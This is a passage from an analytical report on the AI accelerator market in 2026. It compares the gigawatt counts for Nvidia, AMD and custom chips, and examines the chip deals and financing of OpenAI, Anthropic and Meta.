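Michael Cembalest, head of market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan's asset and wealth management business, made a similar count for the large AI labs combined. He published his report, *The Icarus Files: What's next for Nvidia and AI*, on 14 November 2026 and later revised it. The Brazilian article *Chips de IA* (Exame, 2026) gives the revised figures. Nvidia has 12.11 gigawatts (28% of the total), followed by Broadcom's custom chips with 10 (23%), AMD with 8 (18%), Amazon with 7 (16%), Google with 6 (14%) and Cerebras with 0.75 (2%).

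Cembalest based these percentages on announced deals for capacity that the labs plan to deploy in 2026 or later, so they aren't market shares, which measure what suppliers have actually sold. In his report, he credits Nvidia with 83% of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025. In June, J.P. Morgan estimated that Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market would slip from 85% in 2023 to about 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *J.P. Morgan sees a pile of red flags in the AI market*.

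The labs are also only part of the market. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced developers, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. Cembalest's sample appears to be narrower still. Its 8 gigawatts for AMD equal OpenAI's 6 plus Anthropic's 2, so it seems to leave out Meta's agreement to buy up to 6. Adding those 6 gigawatts would put AMD ahead of Nvidia, 28% to 24%, but that would be misleading, because Meta also buys many Nvidia chips without announcing a deal in gigawatts.

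Counting optional purchases in full also distorts the result. AMD's share would fall from 18% to 8% if its total included only the 1 gigawatt that OpenAI has to buy and Anthropic's 2 gigawatts.

The count is very sensitive to such choices. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*, which covered the first version of the report, put Nvidia at 39% rather than 28%. If the other suppliers' totals stayed the same, Nvidia's must have dropped from about 20 gigawatts to 12. Treating one project the size of the Ohio campus differently would be enough to explain that. Even Nvidia's revised total of 12.11 gigawatts is less than the sum of Huang's 12 gigawatts for OpenAI and the 1 gigawatt that Anthropic agreed to adopt in 2025, so Cembalest must have left out some of this capacity or counted it differently.

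Gigawatts also don't measure how much work the chips do. Output per gigawatt varies from chip to chip, so one supplier's chips could use a quarter of a lab's electricity and produce much more or much less than a quarter of its tokens.

Cembalest also cites evidence that competitors are catching up, especially in inference. The MI455X ranks first in Epoch AI's index of estimated inference performance per chip, and Google's TPUs produce more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 at most speeds in a SemiAnalysis comparison using the open model Qwen 3.5. Both results depend on particular assumptions and workloads. He also cites an unnamed lab's quick move to AMD's GPUs. This is almost certainly Anthropic's three-day MI355X project, so it shouldn't count as a second example.

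### Nvidia's results and its response

Nvidia's sales show little sign of customers leaving. Data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $51.2 billion a year earlier. That increase is more than six times AMD's data-center revenue in its latest quarter. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, although that quarter is a week longer than usual.

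Nvidia is also becoming less reliant on the largest cloud companies, several of which design their own chips. Those cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of data-center products, up 71% in a year, while sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses rose 195% to $47.5 billion, according to the Japanese report *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (Mynavi News, 2026). The second group's share of data-center sales rose from about 31% to 44%. OpenAI rents from companies in both groups, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from OpenAI's demand.

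Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter. It links the fall to the launch of Rubin, and new hardware usually costs more to make at first. Price competition could also cause a fall like that. Even at 71%, Nvidia's gross margin would be much higher than AMD's.

Some of Nvidia's strength comes from reserving supplies before its competitors can. In 2027, the Korean memory maker SK hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit of HBM4 and charge AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google $3.70 to $4.10, according to SemiAnalysis estimates cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. An MI455X has 3,456 gigabits of memory, so AMD would pay about $2,400 to $2,800 more per GPU than Nvidia would for the same amount. For a gigawatt of Helios racks, the difference would be roughly $700 million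 to $800 million. Broadcom would also pay more than Nvidia for the memory in OpenAI's custom chips.

More than half of the $530 billion in that article's title is commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity. Guarantees make up only $108.5 billion. The Ohio campus accounts for $105 billion of that, so almost all the risk Nvidia takes on by supporting its customers' credit is tied to OpenAI.

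Nvidia's managers have had doubts about the strategy. Huang reportedly told senior executives in August that he was worried about how many wafers and how much memory Nvidia had promised to buy while cloud companies were turning to other chips. Colette Kress, the finance chief, questioned how Nvidia chose which companies to support and reportedly halved its initial commitment in Ohio.

Competitors have also copied the financing. In June, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced a deal to help Broadcom arrange $35 billion of chip financing for Anthropic. Huang then summoned Wall Street executives to California and demanded something bigger, according to Mint's *Wall Street pledged to mobilize $500 billion for Nvidia*. They pledged to mobilize $500 billion but had provided none of it when Mint published. If financing becomes the main way to win orders, AMD will be at a disadvantage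 against Nvidia, however good its chips are.

### Scarcity or substitution?

OpenAI is buying more from both Nvidia and Nvidia's competitors. It may need more computing than any one company can supply. Or it may be trying to move its work off Nvidia's chips, and buying them only until the alternatives are ready. Both explanations fit its behavior so far, but OpenAI would make different choices under each if Nvidia's chips became easy to get.

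Rental prices are good evidence of scarcity. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Kress told investors in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's old Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Old chips normally get cheaper when much faster ones arrive. The rental rate for the newer B300 has risen more than 60% since the chip was introduced. Kress had an interest in presenting demand as strong, but customers would not accept such increases if they could easily find something better.

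OpenAI's interest in Google's TPUs also fits this explanation. OpenAI is interested even though Google competes directly with ChatGPT and OpenAI has its own inference chip on the way. Bikash Barai, co-founder of the security company FireCompass, told Outlook Business that designing a chip and having enough computing capacity are "two very different problems". Custom chips take time to manufacture and deploy, and OpenAI needs more capacity now.

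Google and Microsoft both buy Rubin, but their purchases are better evidence of customer demand than of a shortage of their own chips. They rent Nvidia's chips to customers whose software already runs on them, so they would have to stock Nvidia's chips even if their own were plentiful.

Jalapeño is the best evidence that OpenAI is trying to substitute other chips for Nvidia's, rather than only add to its supply. OpenAI started designing the chip long before it could help with any immediate shortage, and plans several generations. A company that only wanted more chips would have had little reason to hire a design team. Jalapeño also has to compete for TSMC's capacity, so it adds less than its full 10 gigawatts to the total supply. OpenAI says its aims for the project include lower costs and more control, as well as a secure supply.

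Scarcity also encourages companies to use chips other than Nvidia's. Kress reported that the price of tokens had fallen nearly 60% since May. If a company's token prices fell by 60% while the rent on its GPUs rose by 60%, it would need four times as many tokens from each GPU to keep rent at the same share of its revenue (1.6 ÷ 0.4 = 4). Better software can provide some of that increase, but the pressure makes it worth paying engineers to get models running well on AMD's chips or TPUs. Much of the benefit of that work remains even if Nvidia's prices fall.

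Lior Prosor, a co-founder of the venture fund Deep33, expects Nvidia to lose some of its share of the inference market, which seems the most likely outcome. Scarcity explains the number of suppliers and the speed of the recent deals better than a plan to leave Nvidia does, but OpenAI's work on its own chip is hard to explain without such a plan.

AMD would have the most to lose if the shortage ended, because the last five gigawatts of its deal with OpenAI are optional. By contrast, OpenAI has promised to use Nvidia's equipment in Ohio, and it will have spent years fitting Jalapeño to its own models.

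## How Anthropic and Meta bought AMD chips

OpenAI is one of three AI developers that have agreed to use gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. Meta agreed to up to 6 gigawatts in February 2026, and Anthropic to up to 2 in July. Meta's terms are nearly identical to OpenAI's, but Anthropic's are very different, partly because Anthropic already had other alternatives to Nvidia.

### Anthropic's four kinds of chips

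On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic lists four families of chips it uses for its Claude models: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner. Anthropic has said it trains and runs Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips, according to Wccftech's *Amazon Doubles Down On Anthropic With $5 Billion Fresh Injection*. It has also arranged up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and 5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom, Converge Digest reports. The table shows Anthropic's largest known spending commitments for each kind of chip.

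| Supplier | Main chips | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161 billion in equipment leases |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110.0 billion |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda (neoclouds) | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $86 billion |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion |

The Google and Amazon figures come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), and the SpaceX figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a September draft of the filing, gives the Broadcom and AMD amounts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes the Nscale and Lambda figure from the Wall Street Journal.

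Even Anthropic, the usual example of a company that has diversified its chips, may spend about $206 billion on Nvidia capacity from these three suppliers, roughly ten times the AMD figure. But much of that spending is flexible. In the September draft, Anthropic could cancel most of its SpaceX capacity with 90 days' notice, whereas it must pay Google and Amazon the difference if it uses less than it promised. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic could more easily give up Nvidia's chips than TPUs or Trainium.

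Anthropic therefore depends less on Nvidia and more on two cloud companies that sell competing AI models. It warns in its S-1 that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In response, it leases computing equipment in data centers that outside partners build and manage for it, through a program called Anthropic Direct.

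### How Anthropic assigns work to chips

Anthropic manages its capacity "as a single, fungible pool", according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. Its software sends each workload to the chips where it will be most productive. Anthropic has not published the rules it uses, but a made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose it has two racks, each with a different chip, and two kinds of work, reading long prompts and writing long answers.

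| | Prompts read per hour | Answers written per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rack A | 10 | 10 |
| Rack B | 6 | 9 |

If each rack splits its time equally between prompts and answers, the two together read 8 prompts and write 9.5 answers an hour. If rack B only writes answers and rack A spends 80% of its time on prompts, they still read 8 prompts but write 11 answers, 16% more from the same hardware, even though rack A is better at both jobs. A chip that does worse than Nvidia's on every benchmark can still be a good addition to a fleet if the gap is smaller on some kinds of work than on others.

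The gain depends on software that runs well on both racks. If the newest model didn't yet work on rack B, the other rack would have to do all of that model's work.

### Does the mix save money?

Anthropic says it benefits from using chips from several suppliers, but it has not published a comparison with a single-supplier fleet or the share of its work that runs on each type of chip. The most relevant public figure is revenue per dollar spent on computing, which rose from $0.63 in 2025 ($4.6 billion in revenue and $7.3 billion in computing costs) to $2.07 in the second quarter of 2026 ($11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs).

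This is a large improvement but weak evidence about chips, because the ratio also rises when customers buy more, when prices go up, or when Anthropic spends a smaller share of its computing on research. Research matters a lot here because serving customers accounted for less than a third of the $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

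The case for bargaining power is stronger. Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy argues that a customer able to move work across four platforms "negotiates very differently than one that can't". OpenAI may have got cheaper Nvidia chips in the same way, just by considering TPUs. But nobody outside these companies knows what Anthropic pays, so the size of any discount is a guess.

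Some evidence also suggests that being able to use several kinds of chips helps with supply. In May 2026, Anthropic took all the available capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Converge Digest (2026). A company whose models ran only on TPUs couldn't have used it. But even with four kinds of chips, Anthropic still describes access to computing as a constraint on its business. The variety also doesn't protect it from a disaster in Taiwan. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic lists its dependence on TSMC's factories there as a significant risk.

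Anthropic has told investors that its assignment software "took years and significant investment to build", without giving an amount. If each extra platform needs the $50 million a year of engineering estimated earlier for AMD, three would cost $150 million a year. Anthropic spends about $22 billion a year on computing at its second-quarter rate, so the mix would cover that cost if it reduced spending by 0.7%. If the engineering cost ten times as much, the mix would need to save 7%.

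Delay may be a bigger problem than salaries, because each new model needs fast kernels and numerical checks on every platform before it can use the whole pool of chips. Moorhead says that switching is still difficult, especially in training, and that only the biggest AI companies have the resources for it. OpenAI is one of them, and Forlini reports that it has been trying to replicate Anthropic's setup. OpenAI is starting later, but AI-written kernels may let it build a similar system much faster than Anthropic did.

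### AMD's investment in Anthropic

On 22 July 2026, AMD and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 Series GPUs in Helios racks. Deployment of the first gigawatt would start in the first half of 2027. The announcement contains no binding minimum. It was the first confirmation that Anthropic already used AMD's older MI355X, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*.

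AMD committed to investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic. It was to invest half of that by buying shares privately alongside Anthropic's stock market listing in November, according to Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD’s Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026). In OpenAI's deal, by contrast, OpenAI receives equity in AMD.

Reuters' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* (2026) calls the agreement the latest "so-called circular deal", in which a chipmaker invests in a company that buys its chips. The description is fair, but there is little reason here for the usual worry that the customer can't pay without the supplier's money. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, so it could have paid for all the AMD capacity without AMD's $5 billion.

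Anthropic's deal was much cheaper for AMD than OpenAI's. If Anthropic takes the full 2 gigawatts, AMD will have invested at most $2.5 billion per gigawatt and will own Anthropic shares in return. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's warrant would cost AMD about $14.4 billion in shares per gigawatt. Anthropic may have negotiated lower chip prices instead, and the prices in both deals are not public. But AMD was also in a stronger position by July 2026, because Helios was about to ship and already had two well-known customers.

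OpenAI gets more AMD shares if it keeps buying, so it might choose AMD even when another chip is slightly better. The published terms offer Anthropic no such reward, so if it orders the second gigawatt, that will be better evidence of the chips' quality than an order from OpenAI.

Anthropic and AMD also plan to use Claude to improve ROCm, and AMD will adopt Claude across its engineering teams. Improvements to ROCm will often help OpenAI too.

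### Meta's agreement

Meta had far more experience with AMD than OpenAI did when it signed. Lisa Su said on AMD's February 2026 analyst call that Meta had already deployed hundreds of megawatts of MI300 and MI350 GPUs. In AMD's announcement (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the new deal an important step "as we diversify our compute".

According to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Meta made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt, directly or through others. Meta also received a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, and it must buy 6 gigawatts to earn them all. The warrant expires on 23 February 2031, about four and a half months after OpenAI's.

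Meta's warrant, like OpenAI's, depends on AMD's share price. According to AMD's filing, Meta's shares vest only if AMD's stock reaches a series of prices that "escalate to $600 per share for the final tranche", the same final target as in OpenAI's warrant. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, repeated the $600 figure on the February call. A Reuters report carried by Business Standard in November 2026 incorrectly says that only OpenAI's warrant depends on the share price.

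Hu expected the deal to bring in "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", which means at least $10 billion and probably much more. Reuters' figure for the whole deal implies $10 billion per gigawatt, which therefore looks more like a minimum than a maximum.

Analysts on the call were skeptical. Vivek Arya of Bank of America calculated that AMD was giving away roughly $30 billion of stock for $30 billion to $35 billion of net income, and asked why a good product needed such an incentive. Su replied that the deal would raise earnings per share and that working closely with Meta would improve AMD's later products. Arya's question has become harder to answer because Meta's warrant would be worth $86.4 billion at $540 a share, although AMD's other shareholders have also gained from the higher share price.

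Arya and UBS's Timothy Arcuri asked whether other large customers would want the same terms. Su answered that very few companies buy on this scale. Anthropic's deal five months later supports her answer, because AMD won another gigawatt-scale customer without announcing a warrant.

### A GPU adapted for Meta

Meta is getting its own version of the MI450 for its first gigawatt. AMD builds its GPUs from many small chips, so it can change the balance of computing, memory and networking by combining them differently. Su said the engineers designed the hardware around Meta's most common future workloads. Meta, like OpenAI, has helped shape AMD's designs. It also advised AMD on the original MI450, and the two companies developed Helios together.

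Hu said that Meta's version needed no additional tape-out, which suggests that AMD can assemble it from chips it already makes for the standard product. Su estimated that at least 95% of the software work on it will carry over to AMD's other GPUs, so OpenAI gets many of the bug fixes that Meta's engineers contribute. But Meta's GPU probably uses the same wafers, packaging and memory as OpenAI's, so making more of one uses supplies that could go into the other.

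Meta was still testing its first Helios racks in late October, according to AMD. AMD also agreed to invest $1 billion in Meta's new share offering, so each company now provides equity to the other. Asianet Newsable's *AMD To Invest $1B In Meta Stock Offering As AI Partnership Expands* reports that Nvidia announced a $3 billion investment in the same offering and that Meta plans to expand its use of Nvidia's hardware. Like OpenAI, Meta is buying more from both suppliers.

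### The three buyers compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use today | Almost entirely Nvidia; first Helios racks | Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia and AMD | Nvidia, AMD and its own; testing Helios |
| AMD commitment | Up to 6 gigawatts, 1 binding | Up to 2 gigawatts, binding amount not announced | Up to 6 gigawatts, 1 binding |
| Direction of equity | AMD shares to OpenAI | AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic | AMD shares to Meta; AMD invests $1 billion in Meta |
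| Own chip | Jalapeño, due in service by the end of 2026 | Building a design team | MTIA |
| Ability to pay from profits | None in 2025: operating loss of $20.9 billion | Limited: 11% adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 | Strong advertising profits, but also raising outside money |

The entry on Anthropic's own chip comes from Benzinga (2026), which cites a Reuters report that Anthropic is hiring hardware and software engineers for the project. The figure for OpenAI's loss comes from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors.

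OpenAI stands out because it needs the warrant's value much more than Meta, which has nearly the same warrant. That value is an estimated $14.4 billion per gigawatt, more than OpenAI's entire 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion. For Meta, the same amount is about a tenth of the $135 billion to $145 billion it expects to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. A fall in AMD's share price could seriously damage OpenAI's plan for paying for its computing, while it would be a minor problem for Meta.

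Meta's plans also cost more than its profits can cover. It is selling about $37.5 billion of ordinary and convertible shares, and may sell up to $60 billion more from 2027. But if investors lost interest, Meta could pay for a smaller program with its advertising revenue. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of only about $1.8 billion on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, but it has a large cash reserve. OpenAI and the neoclouds that buy chips for it depend much more on continued funding from investors and lenders.

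### Competing for AMD's output

The three agreements total 14 gigawatts. AMD plans roughly 3 gigawatts for 2027, which would be just enough for the first gigawatt of each. AMD will have shipped part of OpenAI's and Meta's first gigawatts by the end of 2026, but Oracle, Microsoft and other customers also want racks. Little may therefore be left in 2027 for anyone's second gigawatt.

If AMD stayed at 3 gigawatts a year, it would need almost five years from the start of 2027 to supply all 14 gigawatts, and both warrants would have expired by then. To finish before OpenAI's deadline in October 2030, it would have to average about 3.7 gigawatts a year. That seems achievable because AMD's AI business is growing quickly, but that pace would leave no chips for new customers.

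AMD already can't meet demand. As it works to secure more components, it is coordinating with customers on when and where their new systems will start running, according to Arab 48's *مبيعات مراكز البيانات تقفز 97% وتدفع نمو إيرادات "إيه إم دي* (2026). Su said in November that AMD could redirect some supplies between PC and data-center processors. AMD expects PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, so it may be able to shift supplies to the server processors in Helios. That shift won't help much with high-bandwidth memory, which PCs don't use and which The Indian Express' *AMD forecast eases AI spending fears as data-center sales surge* describes as scarce.

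AMD has not announced who would get racks first in a shortage. If it plans deliveries around finished data centers, customers with power and buildings ready will have an advantage. Meta can pay for its own sites, while OpenAI relies partly on TensorWave, which has yet to open any of the 457 megawatts it promised. Su has said that AMD is "selectively investing with our lead partners" to line up data centers years in advance, which could help OpenAI if AMD supports the neoclouds OpenAI uses.

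Competition for AMD's racks may be less severe than it appears from the list of customers, because some of the racks that Microsoft and Oracle buy will probably serve OpenAI. But AMD has a financial reason to favor Anthropic with any racks it hasn't already promised. If chip prices are similar, AMD keeps more of the value of a sale to Anthropic, which earns no AMD shares by buying. AMD would be unwise to favor Anthropic too much, since it has contracts with OpenAI and Meta and needs both as long-term customers.

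A shortage would hurt OpenAI more than the others. If AMD's racks came late, Anthropic could move some work to TPUs or Trainium, which it already uses on a large scale. Until Jalapeño is available in large numbers, OpenAI would mostly have to rent more from Nvidia, the company it was trying to rely on less. It could also lose AMD shares, because the warrant counts only chips that OpenAI and its partners have bought by October 2030, even if a shortage kept them from buying more. The unpublished purchase agreement may protect OpenAI against this, for example by reserving part of AMD's output or extending the deadline. If it doesn't, OpenAI has good reason to order its second gigawatt before it knows how well the first one works.
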